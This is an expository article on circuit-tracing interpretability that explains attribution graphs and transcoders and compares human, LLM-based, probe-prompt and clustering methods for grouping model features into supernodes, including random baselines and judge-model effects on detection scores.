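# Comparing automatic and human groupings of model features, and the use of random-grouping baselines

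## Features, attribution graphs and supernodes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's internal activity to work out how the network produces its outputs. Circuit tracing, one of its methods for language models, produces a diagram for a single prompt that shows which internal units contributed to the model's next word and how strongly each unit influenced the others. A raw diagram can hold hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers sort them into named groups and read the groups instead. They used to do this by hand, and since late 2025 several programs have done it automatically.

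A standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the two steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. This required units that a person can interpret.

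### Features and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses neurons to process each position separately. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

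A feature is a unit of a model's internal activity that researchers interpret as representing something. One feature might respond to the word "Dallas", another to discussions of Texas law. A feature can be a neuron or a direction learned by a sparse dictionary. Researchers train this second network to re-express the model's activity in a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once.

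The two main kinds of dictionary are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder encodes the model's activity at one point as a short list of active features, then reconstructs the activity from that list. A transcoder is trained to produce an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates what the layer computes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the methods paper behind the Haiku study, uses transcoders for this reason. With autoencoders, the path from one feature to the next runs through the MLP's nonlinear computation. A transcoder replaces that computation, so one feature's direct effect on another can be calculated with multiplication and addition.

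In symbols, if $x^{\ell}$ is the activity entering layer $\ell$, the features there have activity $a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell})$, where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. A per-layer transcoder rebuilds the MLP's output from the features of that layer alone. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to that layer's output and to every later one:

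$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps most features silent.

The imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues took an 18-layer research model and swapped in the largest dictionary they had trained for it, with 10 million features, the combined model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases. Not everyone thinks a dictionary is necessary. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups plain MLP neurons, so in the comparisons of groupings, "feature" covers both dictionary features and neurons.

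### Building the graph and cutting it down

An attribution graph describes the model's computation on one prompt. To build one, a program runs the prompt, replaces the MLPs with the transcoder, and adds fixed "error" terms to make up for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. It also holds the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The resulting model produces exactly the original output on that prompt. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. A feature active on two tokens has two nodes.

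An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity of the source times the strength of its connection to the target. In an invented example, if a Texas feature has activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the edge between them has weight 2. All the edges coming into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold, so the graph splits each feature's activity into contributions from earlier nodes. The method freezes attention, so the graph doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. On prompts where the key step happens in attention, such as picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, the graph can omit the most important part of the computation.

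Even with sparse features the full graph is too large to look at. The largest Haiku dictionary had 235 active features per token on average, so a ten-token prompt would give more than 2,000 feature nodes. Pruning keeps the influential ones. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. It then adds up the strength of all paths, direct and indirect, from each node to the output tokens:

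$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, and the algorithm weights each output token by its probability. It ranks the nodes by this influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. A similar step then prunes the edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

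The pruning threshold strongly affects how many nodes are left to group. On one acronym prompt, a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and a threshold of 0.7 left 27. The same threshold can also leave very different numbers of nodes in different set-ups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with per-layer transcoders. Its denser graphs had about 585 features at 0.7, and its Dallas graph came down to 42 features only when pruned at 0.40. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) used the same model with a cross-layer dictionary and a threshold of its own, and its Dallas graph had 1,182 features, about 28 times as many.

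In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library, *circuit-tracer*, and an interface on the website Neuronpedia where anyone can generate and annotate attribution graphs.

### Why features need grouping

A pruned graph is still hard to read, partly because many of its features do nearly the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it mattered only that the word starts with D, and all three features fed the same later nodes. The researchers merged them into a supernode, a named set of features that play the same role in the graph. The arrows between supernodes summarise the arrows between their members, roughly by adding up what the source group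 sends to each member of the target group and taking a weighted average of those totals.

Part of the duplication comes from the dictionaries, because sparse training tends to split a general concept into many narrow features (called feature splitting). Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary may well leave the annotator with more features to group, even though it reproduces the model more accurately.

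On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues sorted features by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Grouping makes the graph readable. Dallas features feed Texas features, which feed "say Austin". Capital features feed "say a capital", which also feeds "say Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The researchers fixed their groups before they tested this explanation by steering the model (changing the activity of chosen features while it ran). In a survey of circuit research hosted by Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, with Texas features followed by "say Austin" and shortcuts alongside them.

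Which group a feature belongs in depends on the prompt, so a program cannot look it up in a fixed table. For example, one of Haiku's Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. On the Dallas prompt, the legal part is irrelevant and the feature fits with the other Texas features, but on a question about state legislation an annotator might put it in a different group. On a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the Jordan group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, because its response to Jordan was the relevant part of its behaviour on that prompt. Someone reading a general description of that feature would probably not put it there.

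Annotators also leave features out, often deliberately. In arithmetic prompts, many features seem to indicate only that the text is about maths. The model needs them, but they do not explain how it gets the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues often left them out of their diagrams. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the human annotation on Neuronpedia groups just 21 features into five supernodes. A program can therefore differ from a person in which features it groups together or in which it leaves ungrouped.

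### Concepts and output words

The "Texas" features represent a concept and are active when the text is about Texas, while the "say Austin" features raise the probability that the next token is "Austin". Features tied to particular input words are common in early layers, and features that promote particular output words are common in late layers. More abstract features tend to lie in between.

Features that detect a word are easy to confuse with features that promote it. The Dallas graph can contain a "capital" group, which is active on the word "capital", and a "say capital" group, which pushes the model to write it. On the Dallas prompt alone, one of Birardi and Paulo's features appeared to detect the word "is", because it was active there. When they tested it on other short prompts about the same concepts, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" just before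 "capital city". They concluded that the feature promotes the word "capital" and does not specifically detect "is".

Example texts can also make features with different roles look alike. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the example texts. It represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". In late layers, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that are active just before a certain word but make that word *less* likely. The Dallas graph has one for "Austin". Judged by the texts that activate it, this feature belongs with the "say Austin" features, but it has the opposite effect. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the members of a supernode to push later nodes in the same direction, which would exclude this feature.

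Scoring has to account for whether a group is a concept group or an output group. The texts that activate a concept group should share a subject, whereas those that activate an output group may have little in common apart from the next word. Patel and colleagues therefore give their program both example texts and the tokens that each feature promotes and suppresses, and they allow only output features into output groups.

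### The cost of doing it by hand, and the problem of checking a program

Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours, and Birardi and Paulo say it takes an experienced reader about two hours. Both took the figure from earlier work led by Jack Lindsey rather than timing the task themselves, so it is best treated as an informed estimate. The Neuronpedia survey counted over 7,000 graphs generated on the site. At that rate, annotating all of them would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours, or several years of full-time work for one person. Many of the graphs would yield little insight, since Lindsey and colleagues say theirs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The survey lists automatic grouping among the field's open questions.

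Ameisen and colleagues had already tried simple versions of automatic grouping, clustering features by what they write into the model or by their connections in the graph, and found that none covered the range of groupings they needed. Newer programs are claimed to do better, but this is hard to assess because nobody had a measure of a good group. Ameisen and colleagues call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge. Arora and colleagues had to choose something for their program to optimise, and they remark that because earlier grouping was all manual, it is unclear in advance what properties a good supernode has.

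To judge how well a program groups features, we need to compare its groups with both a person's groups and random ones. Matching a person's score shows little if the test is so easy that almost any group would pass. This is a real risk with the Dallas graph, because all its features are active on the same few words about an American city and its state. Five features picked at random may well look related, and a language model asked to name the set will probably find a plausible name. Patel and colleagues therefore scored human, automatic and random groupings side by side. The value of this comparison depends on how they made each kind of grouping.

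## How people and programs form the groups

### Grouping by hand

A human annotator usually starts at the output and works backwards. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example from Ameisen and colleagues, a "say DAG" feature feeds the answer, "DAG". Features one step further back promote the first letter of a particular word in its correct place in the acronym, and features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" come before those. The finished diagram shows these three paths, along with features that indicate the text is inside an acronym. "National" had very little influence on the answer.

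The annotator must decide what the feature at each node represents. According to Arora and colleagues, manual work has relied mainly on the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. Researchers get the token lists by converting the feature's output directly into next-token scores, skipping the layers in between. Patel and colleagues say that people also use the prompt and the surrounding features in the graph. Layer and token position help too, for example in telling output features from input features.

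On Neuronpedia, the annotator pins a few features to a smaller graph and merges them into named supernodes. Neuronpedia describes this smaller graph as something the user builds from hypotheses about the model. So the annotator picks out features that fill in an explanation and stops when it seems complete, rather than classifying every feature in the full graph. An ungrouped feature may be irrelevant, it may duplicate one already pinned, or the annotator may never have opened it. This is a problem for any test that treats ungrouped features as non-members.

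The human groupings in Patel and colleagues' comparison come from 15 Gemma-2-2B graphs in a demonstration of *circuit-tracer*. The prompts cover acronyms, small sums, analogies about countries and currencies, subject–verb agreement, and simple facts in English, French and Spanish. On average, the annotators grouped about 34 features per graph into six or seven supernodes.

### Sorting descriptions with a language model

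Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest program that would give useful groups. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to write a short description of every feature in the pruned graph and then sort the descriptions.

GPT-5 mini labels each feature using five texts that strongly activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and lists of the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. Its instructions are to rely mainly on the texts, because the token lists are often noisy, and to use a "say X" label only if the marked tokens are structural words, such as "in" or "the", and X consistently comes next. It writes a label of one to five words, followed by a few fragments of detail. On the Dallas prompt, the labels included "Texas (state)", "say capital city" and "capital (economics)". The last label describes a feature that responds to "capital" in texts about loans and markets.

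At this stage, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt under study, with an instruction to use it only to resolve ambiguities. Including the prompt brings the descriptions closer to what a person would write, since a person knows the prompt too. It could also bias the descriptions towards the prompt's subject and make the features of one graph look more alike than they are.

The grouping then has three phases. In each, GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. It no longer receives the example texts, so a mistake in a description carries over into the grouping.

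1. GPT-5 mini receives the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence on the output. It sorts them into named groups and leaves out any that seem irrelevant. The names can have at most five words and have to come from the members' descriptions.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50, along with the name of each existing group and the reason for it. It assigns each feature to a group or leaves it ungrouped. It can also create a new group, but the instructions say that this should be rare.
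3. It receives the full list of groups with their members. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones, and moves features that are clearly in the wrong place.

The 50 most influential features largely determine which groups exist. A graph with 585 features needs about eleven more batches, and Patel and colleagues found that most of the additional features went into existing supernodes. Their Dallas graph fit entirely in the first list, so the second phase had no features to assign.

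The third phase sets how fine the groups are, depending on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, features for the surrounding Southern states might share one supernode while features for Texas have a separate one. On the 15 demonstration graphs, this phase reduced the average number of supernodes from 11.1 to 8.3 and the number of grouped features from 250 to 208.

Some of the instructions settle questions on which annotators could reasonably disagree. GPT-5 mini has to separate groups for X, "say X" groups, and groups that suppress X. It has to leave out features that only reflect grammar or punctuation unless they are central to the prompt. It also has to put features that respond to a different sense of a word in the prompt into a fallback group, so "capital (economics)" would go under a name like "capital (general)". A person might instead put that feature with the other "capital" features,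 because on this prompt it is active on the same word. Ameisen and colleagues made that kind of choice when they put the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan group.

The instructions also give GPT-5 mini mixed guidance on how much to group. They state that leaving a feature ungrouped "is not a failure", but also that it should prefer a plausible existing group for borderline features. The number of grouped features probably depends a good deal on this wording, so a different number would not necessarily mean that the program had interpreted the graph better or worse.

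The program costs about 5 cents to run on a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents on one with 585. It is cheap partly because, as Patel and colleagues point out, it doesn't use a feature's layer, token position, or connections to other features. Influence affects only the order in which GPT-5 mini receives the descriptions. The program can therefore put two features with similar descriptions in one supernode even if one is active on "Dallas" in an early layer and the other on the last token in a late layer.

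### Sorting features by how they respond to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo posted their method in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their program runs the features on prompts written for the purpose instead of a fixed set of example texts. A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt and, where available, in the model's output. It then writes four or five probe prompts about those concepts, with wording close to the original. The probes for Dallas included "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The program measures each feature's activity on every token of every probe.

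It then summarises these measurements. For each probe it records the peak token, which is the token on which the feature is most active. It also divides tokens into content words and function words, using a fixed list of 87 English function words such as "is", "the" and "of", and compares the feature's highest activity on each kind:

$$\text{function-word lead} = 100 \times \frac{\text{max}_{\text{function}} - \text{max}_{\text{content}}}{\text{max}_{\text{overall}}}$$

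Another measure is how concentrated a feature's activity is. For each probe where the feature is active, the program calculates (peak − mean) / peak, then takes the median over those probes. A value near 1 means the feature is active on very few tokens.

Each feature gets the first role in this list whose conditions it meets:

| Order | Role | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semantic-Dictionary: detects one word | The same peak token on at least 80% of probes, and at most one distinct peak token |
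| 2 | Say-X: promotes a word | Function-word lead of at least 50, confidence of at least 0.90 that the peaks fall on function words, and layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship: active across much of the sentence | Median concentration below 0.45 |
| 4 | Semantic-Concept: responds to several related words | Layer 3 or earlier, or at least half of the peaks on content words, or function-word lead below 50 |
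| 5 | Review: excluded from the grouping | None of the above |

There is one exception. A feature that qualifies for the fourth role only because it is in an early layer counts as Semantic-Dictionary.

The feature that looked like a detector for "is" on the Dallas prompt fails the first rule because its peak token varies across the probes. It has almost no activity on content words, so its function-word lead is close to 100. Since it is also in layer 20, it gets the role Say-X.

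A layer-7 feature from another state-capital prompt shows how the Relationship rule works. On "The capital city of Delaware is Dover", its activity on the seven words is 49.5, 51.1, 27.3, 15.6, 41.1, 24.1 and 43.0. The mean is 36.0 and the peak is 51.1, so the concentration on this probe is (51.1 − 36.0) / 51.1, or about 0.30. The feature is active throughout the sentence, and Birardi and Paulo classify it as a Relationship feature.

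The program then names each feature. It names a Semantic feature after the content word where the feature is most active, and does the same for a Relationship feature but adds "related". For a Say-X feature, it looks for a content word within seven tokens of the peak, searching forward from words like "is" and "the" and backward from "of". The layer-20 feature peaks just before "capital", so the program names it "Say (capital)".

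Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. The program leaves a feature ungrouped if its role or name holds on fewer than 60% of the probes. On the Dallas graph, it placed 458 features in eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". It grouped more than twenty times as many features as the human annotation did.

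This method is appealing because anyone can check why a feature is in a group. After a language model writes the probes, the remaining steps follow fixed rules, and each assignment is based on particular measurements. The whole process, including building the graph, takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single modest GPU.

Naming features after single tokens can split a single concept between groups. On a prompt about Huckleberry Finn, the method produced a supernode of 64 features called "Finn" and another of 65 called "uckleberry", which a person would almost certainly have combined. Names can come only from words in the original prompt or the probes, so if the model uses an intermediate concept that the probe-writer didn't think of, the features for it have no suitable name to share. The method works best when someone already has a fair idea of what the graph contains, as with two-step factual questions.

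The thresholds are another weak point, because Birardi and Paulo did not measure how the groups change when the thresholds change. They adjusted the thresholds on a small set of pilot graphs and then froze them. They based the layer limits on what they observed in Gemma-2-2B, so another model would probably need different ones. The word list is specific to English, and a French prompt gave incoherent results until they added French function words. They also describe the four roles as a deliberate simplification of finer clusters in the same measurements.

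### Clustering by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues doubt that example texts and promoted tokens are enough to establish a feature's role. Both center on the token where the feature is active, but the cause may lie much earlier in the text and the effect may come much later. They tested this on 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

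ADAG, their program, therefore groups neurons by what activates them and what they do to the output. For each neuron and each prompt it calculates two vectors:

$$\text{Attr}(f) = \left( x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right)_{i=1}^{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Contrib}(f) = \left( f \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f} \right)_{j=1}^{m}$$

Here $f$ is the neuron's activity, $x_i$ is the vector representing the $i$-th input token, and $y_j$ is the model's score for the $j$-th candidate next token. The input-attribution vector, Attr, has one entry per input token and estimates how much of the neuron's activity came from that token. The output-contribution vector, Contrib, has one entry per candidate next token and estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered that token's score. The main experiments used the five most likely next tokens as candidates. As with attribution graphs, ADAG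 calculates these effects in a simplified version of the model that is linear around the given prompt.

Two neurons belong together if both vectors are similar. ADAG measures similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Let $a_{ij}^{(c)}$ be the cosine between the input attributions of neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, and $b_{ij}^{(c)}$ the cosine between their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the set $C_{ij}$ of prompts on which both neurons survive pruning:

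$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\, a_{ij}^{(c)}\, b_{ij}^{(c)}}{a_{ij}^{(c)} + b_{ij}^{(c)}}$$

If no prompt has both neurons, the similarity is zero.

In an invented example, two neurons have input attributions of (0, 3, 4) and (0, 4, 3) for the tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas". Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. The neurons' contributions to "Austin" and "Texas" are (2, 0) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 6 / (2×5) = 0.6. The harmonic mean of the two cosines is 2 × 0.96 × 0.6 / (0.96 + 0.6), or about 0.74. If the same neurons had a similarity of 0.50 on one other prompt, their overall similarity would be 0.62.

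Suppose the second neuron had the same inputs but contributed (−3, 4), making "Austin" less likely. The second cosine would be −0.6, which ADAG sets to zero, so the harmonic mean would also be zero. A plain average of 0.96 and −0.6 would still give 0.18. The harmonic mean is high only when the neurons agree on both vectors, so a feature that suppresses "Austin" stays out of the "say Austin" group even when the same words activate it.

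ADAG then applies spectral clustering to the table of similarities. This method treats the neurons as points in a network, with a link of strength $S_{ij}$ between each pair. It computes the matrix

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each neuron's links. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues give every neuron a set of $k$ coordinates, and strongly linked neurons get similar coordinates. Finally, k-means, a standard clustering method, divides the neurons into $k$ clusters by their distance to the cluster centres. The researchers choose $k$ by hand. For the state-capital prompts they used 64.

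ADAG puts every neuron in the circuit into some cluster, whereas people leave most features ungrouped. It also forms its clusters over a whole set of prompts at once, so the Dallas graph includes many weak clusters whose names refer to other states. Most of these clusters hardly affect the answer.

#### ADAG's clustering compared with k-means

Arora and colleagues compared their clustering with simpler alternatives on the state-capital prompts, using three measures. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when features are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The spread of cluster sizes is their standard deviation divided by their mean, so it is zero when all clusters are the same size. The third measure is the percentage of feature pairs within a cluster whose contributions have opposite signs for every output token. The table gives results for 16 and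 64 clusters, including plain k-means on the two vectors joined end to end.

| Method | Silhouette (16 / 64) | Spread of sizes (16 / 64) | Opposing pairs (16 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG: harmonic mean, normalised | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Plain mean with negatives set to zero, normalised | −0.10 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.91 / 3.05 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
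| Plain mean with negatives set to zero, not normalised | 0.09 / 0.27 | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined vectors | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

"Normalised" refers to the division by $D$ in the formula for $L$, which strongly affects cluster size. With 64 clusters, the spread in cluster sizes would be about 7.9 if one cluster held nearly everything. K-means reached 4.16, so a few of its clusters must have been very large, while ADAG's were fairly even. K-means also put many neurons with opposing effects together, which ADAG almost entirely avoided.

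ADAG's silhouette score of 0.19 is well above the 0.02 for k-means but still low on a scale that goes up to 1, and one version without normalisation scored 0.27. Many neurons are apparently almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. Arora and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it gave balanced clusters, very few opposing pairs and a reasonable silhouette score.

ADAG also had an advantage on these measures. The silhouette score uses the cosine similarity of the same vectors that ADAG clusters, and setting negative similarities to zero directly discourages opposing pairs. The results are good evidence that the algorithm works as intended, but weaker evidence that it finds better supernodes in general. The comparison included neither a human grouping nor a random one.

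### What information each procedure uses

The same problem arises whenever a test relies on information that one procedure used to form its groups. Patel and colleagues score supernodes partly by whether a judge can match a feature's description to the description of its group. Their program builds most of a large grouping in nearly the same way, by matching feature descriptions to group names in its second phase, so it should do well on this test even if its groups are otherwise no better than a person's. A judge who sees only text can't credit an annotator for putting two features together because they feed the same later node. Similarly, a test of whether group members have similar effects on the output would favour ADAG, which sorts features by those effects.

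| Information | Human annotator | Patel and colleagues | Birardi and Paulo | Arora and colleagues (ADAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | Yes | Five per feature, through a written description | No | No |
| Tokens the feature generally promotes or suppresses | Yes | Yes, through the same description | No | No; uses its measured effect on likely next tokens |
| The prompt under study | Yes | Yes, for both describing and grouping | Yes, to write the probes and as a reference for activity | Yes, through input attributions |
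| The model's likely next tokens | Yes | Top three | Where available, to write the probes | Top five |
| Layer | Yes | No | Yes, in two of the rules | No |
| Token position | Yes | No | Yes, to find the word that a Say-X feature promotes | Only through which input tokens activate the neuron |
| Connections and influence | Yes, followed back from the output | Influence only, to order the features | Influence only, to select the features | Effects of inputs on the neuron and of the neuron on outputs |
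| Activity on other related prompts | Optional | No | Four or five probes | The whole set of prompts |

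## Testing whether a description picks out the group's members

If the features in a group belong together, a short description of the group should be enough to tell its members from other features. Patel and colleagues score groupings by having a language model, the judge, read a description of the group and try to pick its members out of a mixed list.

### From intruding words to detection tests

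The idea is older than language-model interpretability. In topic modelling, a program reads a large set of documents and produces "topics", each of which is a list of words with probabilities. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people could make sense of these topics. They showed people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and asked which word didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If the other five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six.

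Eight people answered each question, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. The researchers compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that generally best predicted unseen documents produced the topics with the lowest scores. A grouping can therefore fit the data well and still be hard to read, so readability is worth measuring directly.

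People can judge a topic by reading its words, but a feature needs a description first, and researchers then have to check that description. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for both steps. As the explainer, GPT-4 wrote a description of a neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. As the simulator, it received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. A description scored higher when these predictions were closer to the neuron's real activity. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues) found high error rates even among the descriptions that had seemed most reliable.

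Simulation also scores broad descriptions too highly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and a simulator using it will predict high activity on every "stop", but its predictions can still correlate highly with the real activity. A description can also be too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'", which misses half of the cases.

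In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used tests that needed less compute, including detection. In a detection test, the judge reads whole texts and decides which activate the feature. If the description is too broad, the judge will accept texts that don't activate the feature, and the score will fall.

### The design of the 15-graph comparison

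Patel and colleagues adapted detection to groups. They used the same procedure to score the human, automatic and random groupings of the 15 Gemma-2-2B graphs:

1. A language model describes each member of a supernode, in the same way as in the program's first step.
2. A second language model receives the list of these descriptions and writes one description of the whole supernode.
3. The judge uses that description to answer two kinds of question.

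In feature detection, the judge sees ten feature descriptions and has to pick the one that belongs to a member of the supernode. The chance level is 10%. In text detection, the judge sees ten texts with the activating tokens marked and has to find the five that activate features in the supernode. A judge that picks five at random will get 2.5 right on average, so the chance level is 50%. A score of 82% means the judge found about four of the five.

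The wrong options in both tests come from ungrouped features in the same pruned graph.

The names that the human annotators gave their groups do not affect the scores. This prevents a program from winning just by writing better labels. It also puts the annotators at a disadvantage, because the describer never receives their reasons for putting two features together and may write a description that fits neither well.

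Patel and colleagues ran each question with five random seeds to make the scores more stable. They averaged the scores over the supernodes in each graph, then averaged across the 15 graphs, which gives every prompt the same weight. If one graph has two supernodes that both score 100% and another has eight that all score 50%, averaging by graph gives 75%, while pooling the ten supernodes gives 60%.

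The program can group as many features as it is given. The fairest comparisons with the human groupings are the runs on the 50 or 100 most influential features, because those supernodes are closest in size to the human ones. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the results were:

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Supernodes | Features per supernode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
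| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Program, top 50 | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Program, top 100 | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Chance level | 10% | 50% | – | – | – |

Random groupings scored far below all three on both tests. The program scored 14 to 17 points higher than the annotators on feature detection, but their text detection scores were practically equal.

#### How precise the scores are

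Patel and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Using five seeds reduces the noise from randomly drawing questions, but it doesn't add any prompts, and many of the 15 prompts are similar. Three are about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one each in English, French and Spanish. Three are analogies that begin with Mexico, two are about the season after spring, and two are nearly the same sentence about a girl or girls whom a teacher sees.

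Suppose the difference between the program and the annotators varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average difference would then be 10/√15, or about 2.6 points, and larger if similar prompts give similar results. A lead of 14 points would be much larger than chance variation would explain, but the differences of 0.1 and 0.3 points on text detection could easily be due to chance.

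The scores for the program's final phase, which merges and cleans up the groups, are another reason to think that small differences mean little. Patel and colleagues say this phase gives a small, consistent improvement in feature detection, but in their results the score rose in three of five settings and fell in the other two. On the top 50 features, it fell from 82.1% to 80.8%.

### Changing the judge

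GPT-5 mini wrote the feature descriptions, formed the program's groups and judged the results. Because a model might match its own wording more easily, Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. They repeated them only for the run that grouped features from the whole pruned graph, which produces much larger supernodes than the human ones.

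| Judge | Human groups, feature detection | Human groups, text detection | Program (whole graph), text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.6% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 72.0% | 70.9% |

On feature detection, the program's groups scored about 27 points higher than the human groups with every judge. On text detection, they scored higher only with GPT-5 mini; the human groups scored higher by 0.6 points with Gemini and 1.1 with Claude. The three text-detection differences are small enough to be noise, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5 mini is biased towards its own work and no evidence that the program's groups are better on this test.

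The choice of judge had a much larger effect on the level of the scores. The human groups' text detection score fell by almost 10 points when Claude replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge, although the groups and their descriptions stayed the same. A score of 75% from one study therefore can't be compared with 80% from another unless both used the same judge.

Patel and colleagues conclude that judge bias does not significantly affect their results. That seems right, but the model describing the features stayed the same when the judge changed. All three judges read feature descriptions by GPT-5 mini, which also wrote the descriptions the program used to form its groups.

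### Why feature detection may favour the program

Feature detection largely repeats the program's own task of matching feature descriptions to groups. The program also left out most of the features whose descriptions fit no group well. Annotators worked with the graph and the features themselves and never saw the feature descriptions.

The "capital (economics)" feature in the Dallas graph illustrates how this could matter. A person might group it with the other "capital" features. If the group's description is "capital cities", the judge is unlikely to pick a feature described in terms of loans and markets, and the human grouping loses a point. The program avoids this by keeping that feature out of the group. In text detection, the judge sees the texts themselves, with "capital" marked as the activating token, and is more likely to make the connection.

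This would explain why the program's lead almost disappears on text detection. To compare the two tests, we can rescale each score so that 0 is the chance level and 1 is a perfect score:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The human groups score 0.63 on feature detection and 0.64 on text detection. The program's groups from the top 50 features score 0.79 and 0.63. So the program does better only when the test uses the kind of information it used to form its groups.

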